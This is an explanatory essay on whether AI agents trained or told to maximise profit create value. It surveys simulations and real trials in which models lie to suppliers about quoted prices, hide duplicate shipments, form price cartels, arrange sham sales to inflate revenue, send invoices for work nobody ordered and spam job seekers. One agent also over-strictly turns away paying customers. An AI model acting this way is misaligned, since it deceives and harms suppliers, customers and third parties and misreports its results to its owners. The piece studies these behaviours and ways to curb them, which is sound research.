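Andon Labs found that the most successful models worked steadily all year and got their stock cheaply, either by negotiating hard or by finding better suppliers. Keeping the machine stocked and finding a wholesaler with lower costs both create value, as in the hospital corridor and supply route examples. But bargaining down the same wholesaler only moves money from the wholesaler to the agent's owner, unless it changes how much people buy.

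Some of the other income was plainly a transfer. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. Refusing a refund for a faulty product similarly takes money from the customer. GPT-6 Sol also sold stock it had promised to remove from the machine. If something was wrong with that stock, its buyers were in the same position as those who bought spoiled drinks at the railway station.

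### Who gained the 35 cents?

In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 a soda, and the supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, the same model lowered the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices.

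The agent gained 35 cents on every soda. Suppose a soda costs each supplier 80 cents, and the agent still sells 100 a week at $2.50. The first supplier loses the 55 cents it was earning on each soda, and the second gains 20 cents. Together they lose 35 cents a soda, the same amount the agent gains, so the lie is a pure transfer. If the second supplier's cost were 90 cents, the lie would also move the business to a less efficient firm, and total surplus would fall by 10 cents a soda.

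Lower shelf prices would change the answer. Suppose the agent cuts its price to $2.25 and sells 120 sodas a week instead of 100.

| What happens after the lie | Agent's profit | Suppliers | Customers | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf price stays at $2.50 | +$35 | −$35 | $0 | $0 |
| Shelf price stays at $2.50, and the second supplier's cost is 90 cents | +$35 | −$45 | $0 | −$10 |
| Shelf price falls to $2.25 | +$35 | −$31 | +$27.50 | +$31.50 |

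The agent's profit rises by the same $35 a week in all three cases. In the third, value comes from the 20 extra sodas, which cost 80 cents each to supply and are worth at least $2.25 to the people who buy them. When the agent paid $1.35 a soda, it had no reason to make that price cut, which would have lowered its profit by $7. So bargaining hard with suppliers can benefit customers, although a discount the agent got honestly would benefit them just as much.

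How much of the 35 cents came from the lie also depends on what the second supplier would have offered if the agent had told the truth. If that supplier would have charged $1.10 to win a new customer, competition between suppliers accounts for 25 cents and the lie for only 10.

Invented quotes also do harm that isn't visible in any single deal. A supplier who keeps hearing them will stop believing real ones, much as employers stopped trusting tailored job applications. Buyers with a real offer would then have to prove it, and suppliers would have to check the proof.

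### Does honesty cost profit?

The model that earned the most never lied, even though lying to suppliers can save 35 cents a soda. By contrast, Claude Fable 5 underperformed in Andon Labs' tests and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company news. A later version, Fable 5.1, ended its solo year with only $5,422.

So an honest model can come first, and colluding doesn't guarantee a good result. But we can't tell from this how much money a model gains by lying. GPT-6 Astra may be better at choosing stock and finding suppliers, and it might have earned even more with invented quotes. A better test would run the same model many times, instruct it in half the runs to quote only true prices, and compare the balances.

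The balances of the two Claude Opus models don't show whether refusing to collude lowers earnings, because both come from solo runs, where there was nobody to collude with. Opus 5.5, which considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, earned an average of $1,947 less than Opus 5, which colluded in every Arena game. But each average rests on only five or six runs, and the gap is smaller than the $2,094 margin of error that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

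The simulation may also make lying more profitable than it would be in real life. A real wholesaler can ask to see a competitor's invoice, and might stop supplying a customer who keeps goods without paying. But real buyers also exaggerate their other offers and often get away with it. I think the results show that several leading models will lie to a supplier when they expect to gain from it, but don't show how much they would gain outside the simulation.

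### Agreeing on prices

Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an Arena test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, gives the details. All three models were buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in.

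Suppose that without the agreement, competition would have brought the price down to $1.75, and the machines would together have sold 120 bottles a day instead of 100.

| Effect of the $2.15 price floor | Per day |
|---|---|
| Sellers' combined profit | +$35 |
| 100 customers who still buy, at 40 cents more | −$40 |
| 20 customers who no longer buy | −$4 |
| Total surplus | −$9 |

The value created per dollar of extra profit is about −0.26. As with the ferry licence, the $9 loss comes from sales that no longer happen. GPT-5.6 Sol's undercutting saved customers only one cent a bottle, so it was almost entirely business stealing. Breaking the promise to the cartel could have helped customers much more. If the models had kept undercutting each other until the price reached $1.75, customers would have regained everything the cartel had cost them.

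Agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error came to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other answered with cuts of its own, which made undercutting unprofitable. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same for language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (cited in *MANGO Arena*, 2026). Their agents saw past prices and sales, and nobody told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level.

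This is a harder problem than the emails in the Arena because competition authorities usually look for evidence that sellers agreed on prices, and these agents had not agreed on anything. It is uncertain how often this would happen outside a laboratory. The simulated markets had only a few sellers and no newcomers, whereas high drink prices on a real street would tempt somebody to install another machine.

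Sellers can cooperate without hurting customers. *MANGO Arena* simulates a supply chain with the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in what shoppers buy cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. Firms can reduce these swings and avoid waste by sharing their sales figures. The game's rules distinguish this kind of cooperation from side deals that hurt customers, which a benchmark could not do if it counted every message between rivals as collusion.

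The models may also have treated the simulation as a game. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew they were in a simulation and competing with other models, and that they behaved worse in the Arena than alone. Bad behavior in a game doesn't necessarily carry over to real business. Andon Labs' co-founder has replied that it is less clear with language models than with people that they reliably separate simulation from reality. The experiments with real money offer some evidence on this, which is not reassuring.

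### Bargaining with farmers

Vending machine simulations don't track the suppliers' finances. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a whole supply chain, with two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers. Language models run all six firms for 90 simulated days, and each tries to maximise its own firm's profit. The model being tested runs one roaster, and another model, usually Claude Sonnet 5.5, runs the other five firms.

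Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most in the tested seat, with an average profit of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $5,577. A simple program that followed fixed rules earned $3,163, more than three of the eight language models did.

Both leaders sold their coffee at high prices, but only Sonnet also bought cheaply. It offered the farms an average of 15% below their asking price, compared with 2–9% for the other models, and paid about $4 a kilogram when the others paid $5 to $7. Because the farms had only two roasters to sell to, Sugiura and colleagues call this advantage "largely a transfer from the farms rather than value created for the market".

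That transfer may have decided who came first. The coffee Sonnet sold had cost it about $17,000 to buy and roast. If half of that went on raw beans, paying $5 a kilogram instead of $4 would have cost it about $2,100 more, enough to put GPT-6 Astra ahead. (The ranking was shaky anyway, since each model had only three runs and Sonnet's profits varied a lot between them.)

Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct when the agents were simply maximising profit. They then gave both coffee roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and warned that any model that missed it would lose its job. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra, running one of the roasters, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at far above the market price. When GPT-6 Astra ran the other roaster too, the two firms made such a deal in all three runs. In one run, each firm sold the other 30 kilograms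 at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and recorded $30,000 of revenue.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused these deals every time, despite having the same target. Kimi K3.1 Pro accepted in all three runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in two. So the model that never lied to a vending-machine supplier arranged sham sales once it had a revenue target. Good conduct in one test suggests good conduct in similar tests, but it may not carry over to a business with different incentives.

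The same trick can also produce profit on paper. In runs with a profit target instead, two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had cost about $7. Each firm booked nearly $12,000 of profit, because the kilogram it had bought went into its accounts as stock worth $12,000. To protect that profit, one of them then turned down both retailers' orders for roasted coffee, since roasting would have used up the $12,000 kilogram first. The swap created no value, and if the retailers couldn't find coffee elsewhere, the refusal left some customers without coffee.

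When the simulator revalued leftover stock at market prices, the two GPT-6 Astra agents made inflated trades with each other in only one of three runs, down from all three. They instead tried to raise the market price used for the revaluation. They stopped selling their best coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the simulator would accept.

Adding a sentence to the instructions worked better. Either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud ended the trades at inflated prices, and the agents went back to ordinary methods such as selling below cost. The original instructions had told them that only revenue mattered and that they could choose how to earn it. These experiments show how agents behave when they are given one number to increase and no limits on how to do it. A sensible owner would write better instructions, though one under pressure to hit a target might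 not.

### Agents that are losing money

Businesses often fail, and an agent that has lost its owner's money may take more risks to get it back. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) tested this in three stages in *Claude Coke*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. First, agents ran small businesses in a simulated supply chain, where ordinary coordination failures bankrupted many of them. Next, the researchers looked at which tools struggling agents used to recover their losses. Finally, agents with a web browser made purchases at a simulated checkout that hid the deal's illegal purpose.

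Hollbeck and colleagues report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent picks and how often it uses them. They also report that the ways an agent finds to relieve the pressure are often harmful, such as trading on the dark web. They repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

It is hard to make a forecast from this. An agent can choose a dark-web market only if it has access to one, and most vending machine owners wouldn't provide it. The third stage is perhaps the most realistic, because one agent in a long chain may see only a form to fill in, with no sign of what the purchase is for. Such a deal may benefit both sides and still lower total surplus by harming third parties.

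Teams of agents may make this worse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) describes 12 simulated consulting and software tasks in which organisations of AI agents improved their business results but fell behind on ethics. This may be because agents that divide up a job each see too little of it to notice the harm.

### Real customers

The experiments with real money began in 2025 with Project Vend, in which Anthropic, which makes Claude, worked with Andon Labs to have Claude run a small office shop for Anthropic's staff. Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and gave discounts to people who asked for them. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal later talked another AI vending machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

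Losses like these can overstate how much value the agent destroyed, because they are partly transfers from the owner to the customers. Suppose a bag of crisps costs $1 wholesale, and someone who takes it for free would have paid 60 cents for it. The owner loses $1, the customer gains 60 cents, and only 40 cents is wasted.

Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests AI agents, gave its agents much more freedom. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes its first attempt, in which one agent took over a phone app for 24 hours, brought in no new revenue and lost $447. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company gave seven agents 72 hours each, along with a computer, an email address and a bank account with $300. It told them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

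Together the agents earned nothing except $5 that one of them paid itself. Most were idle most of the time. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and computing cost about $2,800 more.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check software projects for problems and emailed free reports to their owners. When its email providers blocked it for sending too much, it noticed that the payment company Stripe would email an invoice to anybody. It sent 50 invoices for $49 to $599 each, $12,350 in total, for work that nobody had ordered and that it had not done. In its reasoning, it called this "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 sent another $81 of unsolicited invoices in the same way. It also collected the addresses of job seekers from an online forum and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their résumés. One complained of getting about three emails a day. The researchers stopped both agents and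 cancelled all the invoices.

If the recipients had paid even 3% of what the agents billed, the money would have covered everything the seven agents spent from their accounts. All of that money would have been a transfer from people who paid by mistake. The agents also sent 2,797 emails. If each took ten seconds to read and delete, the emails used nearly eight hours of other people's time, which isn't recorded in anyone's accounts.

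One developer wrote publicly that a free report from Qwen's service was useful, but this is weak evidence because the agent had asked for the mention in exchange for the report. Still, the free reports may have been the most valuable thing any of the seven agents produced, though they brought in no revenue.

### The winner that sold nothing

In December 2026, Andon Labs tried something similar with stricter rules in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three newer models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human help. The agents could not contact strangers to sell them things. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and offer something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

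| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one whose order it could have delivered in time. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly printed funeral programmes and energy reports that builders need for permits. It lost more than Astra because it spent heavily on advertising.

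Claude Fable 5.2 might well come out ahead if the models were ranked by value created, even though its five businesses lost $566 more than GPT-6.2 Astra's five. Much of its advertising spending went to Google, which can show one more advertisement at almost no cost, so that part of the loss was largely a transfer. Its customers presumably gained something too. If Google and the customers together gained over $566 more from Fable's businesses than from Astra's, Fable's created more value overall.

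It is hard to say whether they gained that much. The funeral business made two sales for about $169 each and had the largest loss, $503. A family that needed programmes by the next day might have been willing to pay $400, or a nearby print shop might have done the job for $170. The advertising slots also had value to others, because another business would probably have used them.

The rules seem to have changed how the agents behaved. A ban on contacting strangers rules out most of what annoyed people in the Bottleneck Labs experiment. The rule about chatbots also roughly tests whether a business adds anything beyond what the customer could have had anyway. But Gemini 4 Neon still twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false birth date. The two experiments also used different models, so we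 can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the rules.

Most human founders would also have lost money in their first three days, and a longer test could favour the model that had found some customers. But the agents seem to have been worse at selling than people. Faisal reports that Fable turned 1.7% of ad clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

### What a simulator could add up

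None of these benchmarks ranks models by how much better off they leave everyone. CoffeeBench comes closest, because it reports that the winner got cheap beans at the farms' expense. The total benefit is difficult to measure in real businesses because nobody knows what the builders or the bereaved families would have been willing to pay.

A simulator already contains much of this information. CoffeeBench sets how many people will buy coffee at each price and keeps accounts for the farms and shops as well as the roasters. One could use these to work out what customers and the other firms gained or lost. Sugiura and colleagues also ran the simulation with a roaster that does nothing. The difference in total surplus between that run and one with a language model in charge would estimate what the model contributed. Driving down the price of beans would not raise this score unless it led to more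 coffee or cheaper coffee for somebody.

If Vending-Bench's wholesalers have no costs of their own, its designers would have to add some before anyone could tell whether the $1.00 soda came from a more efficient firm or a more gullible one. The score would also depend on what the simulated customers care about. If they are programmed not to mind stale crisps, a model that sells stale crisps will look as useful as one that sells fresh ones.

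## What does an agent learn when profit is its reward?

Andon Labs told its vending-machine models to make money, but the results did not change the models. A company could also use profit as the reward in training, which is the number that the training process adjusts a model to increase. The agent would run a business many times, and training would make whatever it did in the profitable runs more likely. If runs with invented supplier quotes made more money, the model would tend to invent more of them, without anyone deciding that it should.

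### Why train on profit?

Profit has practical advantages as a reward. Training a model to write good essays requires paying people or running other models to judge the essays, whereas reading a bank balance costs almost nothing. An exam score stops at 100%, but a business can nearly always earn more, so profit keeps distinguishing good agents from better ones. Profit also reflects the combined results of thousands of decisions about stock, prices and suppliers, without anyone having to judge which were right.

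Profit is harder to fake than many scores, but this depends on how it is measured. If the simulator had counted only cash, the coffee roasters would not have gained nearly $12,000 each by swapping overpriced beans. But it would still have counted any payments to the agent that sent 50 invoices for work nobody had ordered, because that money would have been real.

The instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million began as a test of ability. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that language models had almost passed Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can converse like a person, and he wanted a new test of what an AI system could get done in the world. To pass, it would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, while people approved some steps and signed the documents. He thought this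 might be only two years away, and that people should discuss such a system, and probably pause, before anyone released it. He didn't suggest that the $1 million would measure how much good the system had done, and he expected that similar systems could lobby and "degrade rivals".

A later version of the test requires only a tenfold return and doesn't mention selling goods. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from the entrepreneur's newsletter Metatrends, claims that an AI agent called Truth Terminal has already shown this can be done. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the agent $50,000 in bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency online, and its holdings rose to over $1 million. This takes some marketing skill, but anyone who sells such coins is paid by the next buyers, so a model trained to repeat this success would mostly learn to find more buyers.

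Little is publicly known about whether AI companies train their main models on profit, but a related case in advertising is well documented. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that Meta researchers trained to write advertisements, with a reward based on how often people had clicked on past ones. A click isn't profit, but it is often a step towards a sale. In a ten-week test, people clicked on the model's advertisements 6.7% more often than on those of a model trained only to imitate good ones.

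Customers of AI companies can also do this kind of training themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used OpenAI's training service to make one of its models better at winning over simulated customers and social media users. The service rejected their election data, but they found no similar restriction on training for sales or online popularity.

### Ten units of effort

A small model shows how training on profit can raise profit while lowering value. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort and spends *p* on production and *t* on transfers. It keeps 40% of the value it produces, and its customers get the rest.

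**value created = 20√p**

**profit = 0.4 × 20√p + 8√t = 8√p + 8√t**

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Profit is highest when one more unit would earn the same in either use. That happens when 4/√*p* equals 4/√*t*, so the agent puts 5 units into each.

| | Production only | Highest profit |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on production and transfers | 10 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
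| Profit | 25.3 | 35.8 |
| Everyone else's net gain | 37.9 | 8.9 |
| Value created | 63.2 | 44.7 |
| Value created per dollar of profit | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Profit is 41% higher and value created is 29% lower. A developer who watched only the profit would think that training had gone well.

The agent's choice depends on what share of the value it can keep and on what it expects to pay for taking money. If it keeps a share *s* of the value it creates, the best ratio of transfers to production is

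**t/p = (0.4/s)²**

A penalty makes taking money from others less rewarding. For example, an agent that gets caught half the time and has to return the money keeps, on average, half of what it takes.

| Share of value kept | Expected penalty, as a share of what the agent takes | Effort on production | Profit | Value created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 2.0 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 40% | None | 5.0 | 35.8 | 44.7 |
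| 80% | None | 8.0 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| 100% | None | 8.6 | 68.1 | 58.7 |
| 40% | 10% | 5.5 | 34.0 | 47.0 |
| 40% | 50% | 8.0 | 28.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 100% | 10.0 | 25.3 | 63.2 |

When the agent keeps only 20% of the value it creates, everyone else together gains nothing. Letting it keep more helps, but an agent that keeps all of that value still puts 1.4 units into transfers, because they remain profitable. Large enough penalties can stop transfers completely. An agent caught one time in ten would have to pay ten times what it took. The penalty must also cover every kind of transfer, since an agent that finds an unpunished one with the same payoff goes back to the 5/5 split.

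Training may also make the agent more skilled. If it becomes twice as good at transfers but no better at production, it spends 8 units of effort on transfers, and the value it creates falls to 28.3. If it becomes twice as good at both, it keeps the 5/5 split and creates 89.4, more than the less skilled agent created with all its effort on production. So training on profit could leave people better off than they are now and still waste much of what the agent could do for them.

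### Training on what wins an audience

El and Zou ran the best-known experiment on this kind of reward. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: pitching electronics from Amazon, writing campaign statements for congressional candidates, and writing social media posts about news stories. The instructions told the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. Training worked as follows:

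1. The model wrote two versions for the same product, candidate or story.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both versions and chose one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write the version that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the comments.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new items, where a 50% win rate would be a tie. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for problems. In the election and social media tasks, it counted any figure not in the source as disinformation.

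| Task and problem | Model | Contests won after text-feedback training | Texts with the problem, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misleading claims | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, invented figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, invented figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

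One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the description didn't mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. After training, both models also used populist language more often in campaign statements and encouraged dangerous behaviour more often in posts.

In their summary, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3 percentage points increased its misleading claims by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase was a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o scored the pitches three times, and two of the three scores were 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's misleading claims rose by more, but its sales hardly rose.

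Qwen's social media posts are stronger evidence, because the share with invented figures nearly tripled. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased again, and Llama's misleading pitches rose from 2.4% to 3.6% with text feedback. But invented election figures did not increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous behaviour fell slightly.

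The simulated audience is unusual in that it includes a fictional character, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, but the gains carried over to real people in one test. In that test, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's in 56% of 925 choices.

Neither the real people nor the simulated ones received a product, so nobody could return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise and punish invented claims. In the sales task, both pitches described the same product, so the model had no way to improve what the customer got. A seller in a real market can also earn more by finding a better product or explaining who should buy it. This experiment rewarded only persuasion, so it is perhaps not surprising that some of the pitches were dishonest.

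Other training experiments have been more reassuring. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents that have a business reason to deny customers what they are owed. Before each conversation, the researchers check that the model knows what the customer is entitled to, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying. Training on rewards that favoured the business did not raise the rate of lying beyond what chance could explain, and training for honesty clearly lowered it.

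Telling a model to maximise profit can affect its judgement even if it wasn't trained with profit as a reward. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave eight models company documents with ambiguous signs of danger, such as a growing number of workplace accidents. When told to maximise profitability, the models recommended telling the board in 61% of reports, down from 74% without that instruction. Goals of efficiency or growth led models to dismiss risks about as often as a profit goal did. But three of the eight models were hardly more willing to dismiss risks when told to maximise profit.

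### When competition changes the agents

Agents can also adapt through changes to their written instructions, without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, from technology consulting to retail. Each agent had accurate information about its abilities, costs and timelines, but the client, played by GPT-4o, had only what the bidders wrote. After one session, each agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

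Agents given no instruction to lie or to be honest won an average of 6% of contracts before the revision and 37% after it. The share of their messages that contained false claims rose from 48% to 63%, though they had already said something false in at least 84% of sessions before any revision. Much of what they learned was how to win, including how to lie better. If a lie wins a contract for a less able bidder, the client loses too, as when an invented quote moves business to a supplier with higher costs.

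Agents told to revise their approach honestly could also do very well, and Google's Gemini won every contract this way. Ying and colleagues report that honest strategies worked less reliably in new scenarios, where Alibaba's Qwen won 67% of contracts after an honest revision and 100% after a deceptive one. However, the agents with honest guidance were not especially honest. Gemini and another model, Kimi, made over five distinct false claims per session, compared with about four for agents without guidance, though in fewer of their messages. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how honest bidders would do than its labels suggest. The client also had no way to check a bidder's past work.

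A market can make agents less useful even when none of them tries to mislead. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. The agents never learned the payment rules or how they were doing.

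| Market | Correct answers at first | After 25 rounds | Tokens used per answer, at first and after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 500 for each wrong answer | 37% | 94% | 312 and 443 |
| Charge of 1 per token, no fine | 37% | 10% | 309 and 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 and 383 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model produces, and working through a sum takes more of them than guessing. When wrong answers were fined, an agent needed 80% correct answers to break even, so careful agents survived. When tokens cost money and wrong answers didn't, instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. A buyer in that market would have paid the same for a useless answer as for a correct one. Real buyers often check, and Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately kept the market simple, with one model and one task. But when buyers can't check, cutting costs may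 lower quality without anyone deciding to.

Competition can also favour agents that behave well. In Sakib, Haque and colleagues' *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose memes to post in simulated online communities and earned points for votes. Some memes were harmful, such as ones that mocked people for their ethnicity or disability. When agents were told they would be eliminated if they missed their target, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. But moderators removed some of the harmful memes, and harmless jokes earned more on average.

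In a tournament between the ten models, the three that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, in around nine rounds out of ten, finished last. Both were relatively small models that may have played badly in other ways too. But nine of the ten would have earned more by swapping each harmful meme for a typical funny one of their own. The models chose harmful memes partly because they misjudged which memes would earn the most points. Since avoiding harmful memes was usually more profitable here, training on the points might have taught the models to avoid them.

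Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment didn't deter the agents. The agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time in the round after a removal, compared with 35% after a round without one. That comparison is misleading, because agents that post the most harmful memes will also tend to have the most removals. Those agents would account for many of the rounds after a removal even if each removal made them slightly more careful.

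### Changing the reward

The most direct fix is to reduce an agent's reward by the harm it does to others. This would discourage the vending-machine agent from selling spoiled drinks or setting up beside an identical machine. But it wouldn't reward the agent for benefiting others, and it could discourage useful competition.

Suppose a shop sells 100 bottles at $3 that cost it $1 each. An agent with the same costs charges $2, takes all 100 customers and attracts 20 more. The agent gains $120 and customers gain about $110, while the shop loses $200, so total surplus rises by about $30. If the reward subtracted the shop's loss from the agent's profit but ignored the customers' gain, it would be −$80, and the agent would learn to stay out of the market. The reward has to count others' gains as well as their losses to equal the change in total surplus.

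Economists have a way to arrange payments so that each person's private gain equals their contribution to total surplus. It is named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it in papers from 1961, 1971 and 1973. Everyone reports how much each possible outcome is worth to them, and an organiser chooses the outcome with the highest total. Each participant then pays for the difference their presence makes to the others:

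**payment = others' best possible total without the participant − others' total in the chosen outcome**

**participant's gain = total surplus with the participant − total surplus without them**

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, if three delivery agents value the same loading bay at $50, $40 and $30, the first gets it and pays $40. Its $10 gain equals what its presence adds, because without it the bay would have gone to the agent that valued it at $40. Bidding above $50 would not lower its payment, and bidding below $40 would lose it the bay. Makowski and Ostroy's result requires severe competition for profit to match social contribution, but these payments can make them match with only a few participants.

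However, the organiser needs a report from everyone affected and the power to choose the outcome and collect the payments. Neighbours outside the process can't report how much noise harms them. The payments collected may also not cover the payments owed. If a buyer values a machine at $10 and its seller values it at $6, the buyer pays $6 and the seller receives $10, so someone else has to provide the other $4.

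AI agents make another weakness worse because it is easy to create many of them. Suppose a company would pay $100 for two loading bays together and nothing for one. A rival that values the pair at only $60 enters two agents under different names, and each bids $100 for one bay. Both agents win, and each pays nothing because the other bidders' winning bids would total $100 with or without it. The rival gets both bays free, and $40 of value is lost.

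Developers who train agents in a simulator may not need payments at all. Around 2000, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed what researchers now call difference rewards, for systems in which many agents learn at once:

**difference reward = result for the whole system − result if the agent had taken a default action instead**

If the result is total surplus and the default is doing nothing, the difference reward is the agent's contribution to total surplus. An agent that raises its difference reward also raises the total, because its actions don't affect the amount subtracted, which is the surplus there would have been if it had done nothing. If a thousand agents were each rewarded with the system's total instead, each would learn very slowly, because the total would rise and fall mostly because of what the other 999 did.

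For the four vending machines, the three rewards would be:

| Version | Profit | Profit minus harm to others | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unserved corridor | +$100 | +$100 | +$250 |
| Beside an identical machine | +$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Hidden defect | +$100 | −$150 | −$150 |
| Supply route that rivals copy | +$100 | +$100 | +$600 |

In the effort model, a difference reward would lead the agent to put all 10 units into production. But calculating it requires the total surplus both with and without the agent, which nobody can observe in a real market. A simulator can supply both figures, though an agent trained in one will exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as simulated customers who don't mind stale crisps.

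### Penalties based on complaints

An online marketplace can count complaints, but it can't measure how much value a sale created or even verify that the seller told the truth. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty for AI sellers based only on complaints. In the paper's simulated market, AI sellers described real products, and under pressure to win sales they invented features even when told to be honest. Depending on the model, 63–80% of the claims they added were false.

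The penalty lowers a seller's rating, which then reduces its sales:

**penalty = c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − allowance)**

There is no penalty while complaints are below the allowance, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The number *c* sets how harsh the penalty is. The λ term makes it harsher for sellers with high ratings. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers trust these sellers more and so notice fewer of their lies. In the experiments λ was about 3.6, so a complaint against a top-rated seller counted 4.6 times as much as one against a seller with a rating of zero.

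Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 91% under a strong penalty without an allowance. Buyers were also better protected, because sellers that lied lost customers. But the penalty by itself hardly changed how often sellers lied. They lied less only when they received a short note, after their rating fell, suggesting that they reconsider their behavior. When the note stayed for later rounds, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

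These agents were not learning through training, so they needed the note to connect lying with lost sales. Training on sales over many rounds might teach that connection without a note, but it would probably also teach the agents how often they could mislead buyers without a penalty. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, 30% of misled buyers complain, and a seller is penalized only if its complaint rate exceeds an allowance of 7.5%. The seller can then mislead one buyer in ten without a penalty. If only 10% of misled buyers complain, it can mislead half of its buyers.

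The marketplace therefore needs to know roughly how many complaints are mistaken and how often misled buyers complain. It can estimate how many are mistaken from the complaints against its most honest sellers. It can't easily estimate how many misled buyers stay silent, and some never find out they were misled, for example when a jacket sold as organic cotton isn't.

### Do law and markets already correct profit?

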